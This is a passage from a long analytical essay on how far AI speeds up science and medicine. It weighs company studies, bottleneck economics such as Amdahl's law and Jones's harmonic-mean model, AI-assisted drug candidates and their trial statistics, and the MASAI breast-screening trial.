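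More papers also mean more work for moderators and reviewers. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two a month. It reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported a further rise to 42,152 in October. Few people ever posted more than two papers a month, so the cap could do little about many more people posting one each. Reviewers are also using AI tools. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid it.

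### The materials paper that MIT disavowed

For six months, a much better kind of evidence seemed to exist. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described 1,018 scientists at the materials laboratory of a large, unnamed American company, which had supposedly introduced an AI tool to its teams in random order, as in a randomised trial. Teams with the tool were said to have discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little.

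The paper answered a question that many people were asking, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it. Newspapers reported it and other researchers cited it. Then a computer scientist raised doubts, and MIT investigated. In May 2025 the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor also disowned it.

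Neither the 44% figure nor the finding about the best scientists, which commentators still repeat, is now usable as evidence. There were warning signs from the start, since one student reported the results, the company was anonymous, and no other researcher could examine the data. The careful design made readers more confident, but random assignment doesn't make results reliable if the experiment may not have happened.

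The studies from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI deserve more trust because their teams describe their methods at length, but outsiders still cannot check most of the data. Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory, makes this point in *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, which releases the records of more than 250,000 queries to the laboratory's own scientific search tools. Anyone can use these records to see which citations researchers click and which reports they return to days later. In August 2026 Anthropic described a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations. None of this replaces the missing experiment, but a company could still run it by giving its laboratories AI in random order and counting what they discover, this time with outsiders watching.

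### Which kind of AI produced the famous results

Besides AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI in science is weather forecasting, which also uses specialised models. Both needed far less computing than general-purpose models. Computing is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations performed during training. The figures below are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, except for the ESM3 figure, which its developers published.

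| Model | What it does | Training, in billion trillion operations | Compared with AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicts protein shapes | 3 | 1 |
| GraphCast (2023) | Forecasts weather | 21 | 7 times |
| ESM3 (2024) | Generates proteins | 1,070 | 360 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | General-purpose | 21,000 | 7,000 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | General-purpose | 500,000 | 170,000 times |

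The gap has probably grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that the computing used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much computing as those of 2025, on clusters of chips costing about $200 billion.

AlphaFold 2's final training run took 128 processor cores about 11 days. At Google's public price of $8 an hour for eight cores, renting that computing would have cost about $34,000. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the cheapest leading general-purpose models cost $100 million to train, about 3,000 times as much. The $34,000 excludes salaries and failed attempts, which must have cost far more, but on any plausible estimate AlphaFold's total cost would still be far below the price of a data centre.

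AlphaFold 2 depended mainly on data. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century and placed in a public archive. By the archive's own rule of thumb of roughly $100,000 a structure, replacing them would cost about $17 billion. GraphCast learned from about 39 years of reconstructed global weather. Governments paid for most of this data. These figures are consistent with Storm's earlier judgement that specialised tools will pay off with much less spending. A government that wanted another AlphaFold might do better to fund another archive than another data centre.

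There are two reasons not to dismiss the large models on this account. First, specialised models are growing too, as ESM3 shows, and may eventually need computing on a similar scale. Second, general-purpose models help people to use specialised ones. Codreanu and colleagues compared 15 million interactions with Gemini against an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and found that scientists mostly use Gemini for coding, general analysis and manuscripts, and specialised models for prediction, simulation and generating data. If each makes the other more useful, easier coding should lead to more specialised models. But the evidence so far is about usage, and does not show that general-purpose models caused any particular discovery.

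### When general-purpose models did the science

Since 2025, general-purpose models have also done some scientific work themselves. The clearest examples are in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. The record in laboratory science is shorter and harder to judge.

In February 2025 Google introduced an "AI co-scientist" built on Gemini, in which several copies of the model propose hypotheses and criticise one another's. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria, a question they had spent years answering but whose answer they had not yet published. Within two days the system ranked their answer first, that the DNA picks up tails from various viruses. New Scientist then reported that a 2023 paper by the same group, which the system had been given, already described the DNA as taking virus tails.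 The system had still combined the evidence itself, but it had started much closer to the answer than the first reports suggested.

New experiments are a more convincing test, because the answer is not in the literature. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a general-purpose model, to a laboratory where robots mix and measure samples. Over six rounds the model designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells, using each round's results to design the next. It cut the cost of making one standard test protein by about 40% compared with the best earlier recipe. The improvement is real, but it covers one protein and relied on a laboratory that few scientists have.

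Protein design is closer to medicine. A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, as many drugs must. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (August 2026), Claude's designs worked for 14 of 15 targets, which the company describes as matching or beating leading human experts. A binder either sticks or does not, so this result is much harder to inflate than a survey answer. Designers ordinarily make binders with specialised models, so a general-purpose model that does the job well is taking over the scientist's work of choosing and running those tools. Anthropic places the work in the early stages of drug development and says that many later delays come from policy and operations. The slower work also came afterwards in Anthropic's enzyme project.

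Companies chose all of these cases and reported their own successes. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026), for example, describes laboratories that work closely with the company. The binders and the protein recipe prove that such results are possible, but learning how often these attempts succeed would also require a count of failures, which only the binder result includes.

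## Why faster ideas do not bring equally fast results

Claude's protein binders and the enzyme project's results are both early steps in a long process. Before a binder can help a patient, researchers must test it in cells and animals and then in people, a regulator must approve it, a company must manufacture it, and doctors must prescribe it. Other fields have similar processes. A new crop variety, for example, must go through field trials, and many crops give only one harvest a year. AI can greatly shorten some of these steps but hardly speeds up others.

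### What one faster step does to the whole

Computer engineers calculate the overall gain with Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved step took, and s is how many times as fast that step has become. To use round numbers for illustration, a drug might need 4 years of work before human trials and 8 years for trials and approval. The early work is a third of the 12-year total, so p is 1/3. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, s is 10 and the formula gives an overall speedup of 1 / (2/3 + 1/30), or about 1.4 times. The early work shrinks from 4 years to 0.4, and the total from 12 years to 8.4.

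| Early work | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 |
| None | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| 4 years | 4 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 |
| 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 8.6 |

Even if AI did the early work instantly, it would save only 4 years. Halving the time for trials and approval would save as much without AI.

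The speed-up also depends on whether the total includes the wait for the idea. Amodei points out that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop after a 25-year wait for the idea, or 37 years in total. An AI that makes the wait and the early work ten times as fast cuts the total to 10.9 years, a speed-up of 3.4 times. Amodei's case is strongest for discoveries like CRISPR gene editing, where the facts were available but nobody had put them together.

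### Why Amodei still expects a century in a decade

Amodei accepts that intelligence has limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials also impose limits, as does physics.

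He still holds to his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, because he thinks AI will do a biologist's whole job, not just analyse data. It would choose experiments and run them through laboratory robots or human assistants. He also thinks that most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so thousands of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because the experiments would still take time.

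Clinical trials are the obvious difficulty, and Amodei blames much of their slowness on weak drugs. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients, so a drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge trial. A very effective drug would need a smaller trial, and regulators would approve it sooner. His example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which regulators approved in nine months. He assumes an excellent drug would take about a year from start to finish.

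His forecast depends heavily on that year. Suppose a field starts work on one successful drug a year and each takes 12 years, so patients get one new drug a year. AI then makes the early work ten times as fast, and researchers start ten successful drugs a year. If trials and approval still take 8 years, patients get 28 new drugs in the first decade instead of 10. Twelve of those were already under way, and the other 16 arrive in the last year and a half. If trials and approval take one year, patients get 98, nearly a century's worth at the old pace. In the second decade they get 100 either way, so slow trials delay the rise to 100 drugs a decade but do not prevent it.

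That is a better result for Amodei than Amdahl's law suggests, because the law applies to one drug and he is counting many. But it assumes that somebody can pay for ten times as many trials and find enough patients, and most drugs that enter trials fail. Slow trials also limit learning, because a researcher who needs human results before designing the next drug gets one attempt per decade if each takes 8.4 years, compared with seven if each takes 1.4 years.

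Covid vaccines are also an unusually favourable example. Their trials counted infections, which came quickly during a pandemic. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to run until enough people in the comparison group develop the disease, and a trial of a treatment for ageing would have to run even longer. A powerful drug reduces the number of patients needed but does much less to shorten the trial. A one-year timeline is therefore most plausible for infections and least plausible for the slow diseases that Amodei told Anthropic's investors would soon be relics.

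His argument about adoption is better. Developing a drug is slow, he writes, but once regulators approve it, doctors generally use it. Hospital software has a less encouraging record. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite, for example, a hospital tool that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases.

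### How economists measure a bottleneck

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, gives the most direct reply to Amodei. He treats research as a set of tasks and argues that its overall productivity behaves more like a harmonic mean of the tasks than an ordinary average. The weakest tasks dominate a harmonic mean, so brilliance at one task can't fully make up for weakness at another. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, he gives the example of a cancer project whose productivity is 1 at every task. If AI becomes infinitely good at half the tasks, the project's overall productivity rises only to 2.

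*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) also takes research budgets into account. About a third of research spending goes on things other than researchers' pay, such as equipment and buildings. If everything that third buys became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Doing that part of the work instantly would make research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the saved money on the remaining work would make it 1.5 times as fast again.

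Much larger gains come only when AI also takes over work that people now do. With infinitely capable AI, Jones's formula gives these upper limits:

| Share of researchers' present tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

By this formula, Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about 53% of researchers' tasks. If AI took over 80% of them, it would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. So the disagreement is mostly about how many of a biologist's tasks AI can do, and less about how clever it is. In Erdil and Barnett's list of 14 tasks for medical scientists, reasoning alone was enough for six, or 43%. If all the tasks count equally, AI that took over those six could speed up research at most about sevenfold, which is closer to Amodei's forecast than the word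 "bottleneck" might suggest.

A real laboratory would probably gain less than that. The formula assumes that money saved on one task can speed up the others, but while money can hire more technicians, it cannot make a tumour grow faster. The harmonic mean is also an estimate, which Jones takes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study measured how results varied with the people on a team, not with the machines. Jones also notes that statistical software does in a minute what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet he sees no comparable jump in how fast people have come to understand the economy.

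Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes a similar argument about whole economies. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, and that we are not 100 million times as productive. He calls the remaining slow tasks "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the idea as:

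Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is 1/2, Y equals one divided by the sum of 1/Yᵢ. If two tasks each have an output of 2, total output is 1. Making one task's output infinite raises the total only to 2, the output of the other task.

Jones and Tonetti's history of the American economy supports the point about breadth. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving, the private sector would have lost 87% of its growth in productivity up to 2023. In their simulations, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI follows the historical pattern. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines do the last slow tasks. The 87% is a rough figure, because the paper is a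 preliminary draft and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports Charles Jones's illustrative estimate that replacing all cognitive work would raise GDP by 19%. The post is by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. The estimate leaves out most of the value of longer life, but a treatment has to get past its own bottlenecks before anyone benefits.

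Even before any trial begins, ten times the talent may not bring ten times the discoveries. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. Some economists conclude that ideas have become harder to find. Amodei could answer that AI would bring better researchers as well as more of them, but no one has tested that at scale.

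### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

The path from idea to result is very short for a mathematical proof. Once someone has found the proof, it only needs checking, and a computer can do that if the proof is written in a suitable language. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that computers can check. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to finish it.

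By that evening Andrew Sutherland of MIT had checked that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day the Lean community certified the proof in a post on its blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its members had confirmed that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several separate programs accepted the reasoning. Experts had vetted the formal statement before the proof existed, so nobody had to argue afterwards about what the proof was supposed to establish.

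In medicine, no program can confirm that a molecule will help patients, so it has to be tested in trials, which may take years. If trials and approval took one day, as checking this proof did, the drug in the example would take almost no longer than its early work, and producing ideas ten times faster would make the whole process almost ten times faster.

Easy checking also helps AI to learn. Developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it whenever a computer marks the answer correct, which is much harder to do where success is a matter of opinion. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarises a test of this difference by the evaluation organisation METR. Models were still improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI,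 its researchers found none of the results useful.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. These are early results from one research programme, and newer models may do better. Narayanan says the agents' weaknesses in creativity and judgement could disappear soon. He puts more weight on what happened in programming. AI now writes nearly all the code at many firms, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. People still have to decide what to build and whether it works.

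The Riemann proof is good evidence that AI can find difficult ideas, but it is a poor guide to how soon patients will benefit from the promised cures.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery and that trials would still take years, but they ask whether drug testing itself could go faster, for example through computer simulation or different regulation. Amodei also hopes for faster testing, since better cell, animal or computer models would mean fewer rounds of testing in people. But researchers can trust a simulation of the human body only after comparing its predictions with what happened to real patients, so the first such simulations will depend on slow trials. Regulators and drug companies can cut paperwork and the idle time between trials without waiting for these simulations.

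## Medicine

By December 2026, several drugs that AI had helped design were in late-stage trials, and doctors were using other AI tools to read X-rays and check diagnoses. Most of the promised cures would have to be new drugs, so the evidence on drug discovery matters most.

### From a target to a medicine

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. Researchers call that protein the target.

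| Step | What researchers start with | What they hope to end with | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Data on genes and diseased tissue, published papers | A protein that drives the disease | Rank thousands of proteins |
| Finding its shape | The protein's sequence of amino acids | A 3D structure, with pockets where a drug could sit | Predict the structure |
| Designing a molecule | The structure and a list of wanted properties | Some hundreds of molecules worth making | Propose molecules and estimate how well they bind |
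| Laboratory and animal tests | Those molecules | One candidate fit to try in people | Predict toxicity, plan experiments |
| Phase 1 trial | 20 to 100 people | A safe dose | Little so far |
| Phase 2 trial | Up to several hundred patients | Signs that the drug works | Help to choose patients |
| Phase 3 trial | 300 to 3,000 patients | Proof that it beats a placebo or an existing drug | Little so far |

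AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* takes these trial sizes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale in the United States.

AI has improved most at the second and third steps. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) describes the progression from AlphaFold 2, which predicts only a protein's shape, to AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including possible drugs. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Hassabis founded inside Google's parent company in 2021, has since built IsoDDE, which estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. Isomorphic Labs says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how molecules sit in proteins.

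Such predictions save chemists from making molecules that would fail. In *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug-design projects, projects that could make up to 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time. When the computer first scored 20 molecules for every one made, the success rate rose to 73%. Success meant finding a molecule with the right laboratory properties, which is still several steps short of a medicine.

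Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company listed in Hong Kong, reports savings of this kind in practice. It says it needs 12 to 18 months and 60 to 200 molecules to reach a candidate for animal safety studies, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years (Insilico Medicine, 2026). It has named 31 candidates, and regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials. The speed is plausible, but the company chooses its own projects, and some targets are much easier than others.

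### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

A molecule can bind perfectly to its target and still not help patients, because the target may matter little in the disease. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models how much such mistakes harm drug development. Each candidate drug has one score on a test that researchers can run now, such as a cell or mouse experiment, and another on the outcome they care about, such as approval. The test's *predictive validity* is the correlation, ρ, between the two scores. At ρ = 1 the test ranks candidates exactly as the outcome would, and at ρ = 0 it is no better than choosing at random.

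The chance that a candidate which passes the test will really work is:

P(works | passes) = P(Y ≥ yₜ and R ≥ rₜ) / P(Y ≥ yₜ)

Y is the test score and yₜ is the pass mark. R is the real outcome and rₜ is the level that counts as success. Screening more candidates allows a stricter pass mark. The table applies the formula to a field where 1 candidate in 100 would work, using the same bell-curve distributions as Scannell and Bosley.

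| Predictive validity of the test | Keep the best 1 in 1,000 | Keep the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

With the middle test, screening ten times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 14% to 21%. Improving the test's correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 instead raises it to 23%, with no extra screening. With the worst test, ten times the screening barely raises the chance. Scannell and Bosley find that a gain of 0.1 in correlation can outweigh a tenfold and sometimes a hundredfold increase in screening, and they suspect that many drug researchers would dismiss such a gain as noise.

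"When Quality Beats Quantity" (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain why the cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, while DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster and chemists could make hundreds of times as many molecules. It suggests that once researchers have a reliable test for a disease, they find good drugs and move on, leaving the diseases with poor tests. This is a hypothesis, and the paper's model is a simplification, though using other statistical distributions in it mostly gave similar results. Later history fits the hypothesis fairly well. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in 2020 that the decline in research productivity had stopped around 2010, and gave better information about the causes of disease, much of it from human genetics, as one reason. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs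 whose targets have genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

Better predictions of molecular shape and binding help computers predict laboratory results more accurately, but they do little to improve how well those results predict a drug's effect in patients. AI that chose better drug targets would improve this, so it would be worth more than AI that only designs molecules faster.

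### Rentosertib, the best test so far

Rentosertib is Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. It is the most informative AI drug because AI both chose its target and designed the molecule. Insilico's software ranked proteins using data from scarred tissue, published papers and patents, and put TNIK, a little-studied protein, at the top of one list. Other software then generated molecules to block it.

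*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a candidate, and that 78 healthy volunteers tolerated the drug in phase 1. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a 2026 review, puts the cost at about $150,000 but notes that the company itself reported both the time and the cost.

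AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports the first test of the drug in patients. Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo (17) or to one of three doses (18 each) for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The main aim was to test safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It normally falls in this disease, and existing drugs only slow the fall. In the trial, it rose by an average of 98 mL at the top dose and fell by 20 mL on placebo.

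The 95% confidence interval for the change in lung capacity runs from 11 to 186 mL for the top dose and from −116 to 76 mL for the placebo. These intervals imply a difference between the groups of 119 mL, with a range of roughly −10 to 250 mL. The trial is therefore encouraging, but the drug may have no effect. The 2026 review describes the result as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but the published intervals support only the weaker claim that lung capacity rose in the top-dose group.

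The placebo figure has also changed. BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row* reported the company's first announcement, in which the placebo patients had lost 62 mL. The published paper gives the same top-dose figure but a smaller placebo loss, so the apparent benefit shrank by about a quarter, from 161 mL to 119 mL. Such a change is to be expected with only 17 people in the placebo group.

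The drug's safety also needs testing in a larger trial. Seven of the 18 patients on the top dose had a serious adverse event, against three of 17 on placebo. Even if the drug were harmless, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, another review, calls the safety profile favourable because no serious event in the top-dose group was related to treatment. That finding depends on doctors judging what caused each event, which is hard in patients who are already very ill. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping the drug.

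Insilico began dosing patients in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib in September 2026. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reports that the trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year and compare how fast they lose lung capacity. Boehringer Ingelheim used a similar design to test nerandomilast, a rival drug that the FDA approved in October 2025, in 1,177 patients. Those on the higher dose lost 69 mL less over the year than those on placebo. If Insilico splits its patients into two equal groups and their results vary as much as those of Boehringer's patients, it has about a 60% chance of detecting a benefit of that size. For an 80% chance, the benefit would have to be about 86 mL. The phase 2a result suggests a larger benefit, but small trials often exaggerate effects. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in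 the Pipeline*, Insilico has also planned a 60-patient phase 2a trial in the United States, which would help to show whether the earlier result holds outside China.

The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Rentosertib took 30 months to go from the search for a target to the end of phase 1, and will have taken just over six years from the start of phase 2 to the end of phase 3. A drug that started today, moved at that pace, never paused between phases and then spent a year with regulators would reach patients in the summer of 2036. Amodei's "less than a decade" for ending four major groups of diseases runs out in November 2036. Even at Insilico's speed, drugs would have to be in development already or start almost at once to meet his deadline, unless trials get much shorter.

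### Zasocitinib and the label "AI-discovered"

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, a skin disease that affects an estimated 64 million people (Everson, 2026, *Takeda’s zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*). Takeda, a Japanese drug company, bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion up front. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. It also beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, an approved drug of the same kind, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). pharmaphorum expects the FDA to decide in mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

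Nobody needs to squint at confidence intervals to see that this drug works. The question is how much AI had to do with it.

LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), on a biotechnology investor's blog, dates the start of the project to 2011. Nimbus chose the target, a protein called TYK2, because of human genetics. The difficulty was to block TYK2 without also blocking three related proteins, which raises safety concerns. Extrapolations, an educational site, shows that the four have almost identical active sites. Nimbus's partner Schrödinger, a software company, attacked the problem with a method from physics called free energy perturbation. A computer simulates one molecule gradually turning into a slightly different one, once inside the protein and once in water, and compares the energy that each change takes:

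ΔΔG = ΔG(change inside the protein) − ΔG(change in water)

The new molecule binds about ten times as tightly for each 1.4 kilocalories per mole that ΔΔG falls below zero. Because the method works from the physics of atoms and does not need to learn from thousands of earlier examples, many chemists would not call it AI. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* calls the project the first large-scale use of the method in drug discovery. The team eventually found molecules that bind to TYK2 away from the usual site and so do not affect the related proteins.

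Nimbus did combine the simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, an interviewee working on the drug credits its "AI design features" for how tightly it binds. But AIAIAI.FYI reports that Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, declined in an interview with PharmaVoice to call it the first approved AI drug, since the compound dates from 2020. Tummino's account is more convincing because he has a commercial reason to accept the label. Zasocitinib took 15 years to develop. It is good evidence for using computers in drug design and genetics in choosing targets, but weak evidence for the AI on which investors are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

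The label covers very different things:

| Drug | Who or what chose the target | How researchers got the molecule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (lung scarring) | AI | AI generated it and chemists refined it | Phase 3, results due October 2029 |
| Zasocitinib (psoriasis) | Human genetics | Physics simulation with some machine learning | FDA decision due March 2027 |
| GB-0895 (severe asthma) | Earlier research, which had already led to an approved drug | AI improved an antibody | Two phase 3 trials of 786 people each, results due around the end of 2028 |
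| Baricitinib (for Covid-19) | AI suggested a new use | Conventional chemistry, years earlier | FDA approved this use in 2022 |

On a strict definition, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug by the start of December 2026. The tracker listed none when its editors last checked, on 18 November, and the nearest candidate must wait until 2027. On a loose definition, the FDA had approved one, because baricitinib counts. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI searched its database of biomedical knowledge and proposed this arthritis pill as a treatment for Covid. The RECOVERY trial in Britain later gave it to about half of 8,156 hospital patients. Of those who received it, 12% died within 28 days, against 14% of the others. Doctors might have tried the drug anyway, since they were testing several that calm the immune system. Still, this is one of the few cases in which an AI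 suggestion led to a randomised trial that found fewer deaths. It was quick because the drug already existed and had passed its safety tests.

### Failures and the success rate

Several well-publicised AI drugs have failed. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that its makers announced in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, did not get past phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema cream did no better than a placebo in 2023. In 2025 the American company Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after early signs of benefit faded. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, adds Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial.

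Isomorphic Labs has not yet tested a drug in people. Hassabis said in January 2025 that he hoped to have one in trials by the end of that year. On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment and positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease, and said the money would help to drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials". The investors are paying for the quality of its models, but no trial has yet tested whether those models lead to effective drugs.

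Most drugs fail, so a list of failures proves little without a success rate. The best-known count is in a 2024 paper by Jayatunga and colleagues, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* The table compares their figures with the FDA's rough guide and the 2011 to 2020 average from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a US trade body.

| Trial phase | AI drugs that succeeded | FDA's guide for all drugs | BIO's average for all drugs |
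|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | About 70% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | About 33% | 29% |
| Phase 3 | No results | 25% to 30% | 58% |

The phase 1 result may reflect a real advantage for AI drugs. If they passed at BIO's rate, the chance of 21 or more successes out of 24 would be less than one in a thousand. At the FDA's rate, it would be about 4%. An advantage is also plausible because phase 1 mainly tests safety and how the body handles a drug, and software can predict some of that from a molecule's structure. But companies new to drug-making may have raised the rate by preferring well-understood targets, which are less likely to cause surprises, and by announcing their successes more promptly than their failures.

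Phase 2 trials test whether a drug works, and 4 successes in 10 are too few to show much about the true success rate, which could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Distinguishing a true rate of 40% from one of 29% with reasonable confidence would take about 140 completed phase 2 trials. With such small numbers, the result also depends more on which drugs are counted. If one of the four successes owed little to AI, the rate would fall to 3 in 9, or 33%. Jayatunga and colleagues counted both new molecules and old drugs for which AI had found new uses, and the two face different risks.

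If the phase 1 advantage is real and nothing else changes, the share of drugs entering trials that reach the market would rise from about 8% to 13%, on BIO's figures. A company would then need about 8 candidates for each approval instead of 13, a large saving for the drug industry. But the saving would come from rejecting unsafe molecules sooner, and the remaining molecules might fail more often in phase 2, which would cancel some of the gain. No phase 2 or phase 3 evidence yet shows that AI picks drugs that work better.

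### Breast screening

AI has a better record with patients in screening than in drug development. The largest screening trial is MASAI, in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software trained on earlier mammograms scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with the software marking suspicious areas.

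Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and the share of false alarms was almost the same. These results alone could not show that women were better off, because screening also finds slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings and tend to be more dangerous.

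Gommers and colleagues published that result in The Lancet in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% fall could be due to chance, but it was enough to meet the trial's aim of showing that AI was not meaningfully worse. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced at the next screening, after it, or never. The next round will help to tell these cases apart, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find. The trial was not designed to measure deaths, which would take many more women and years.

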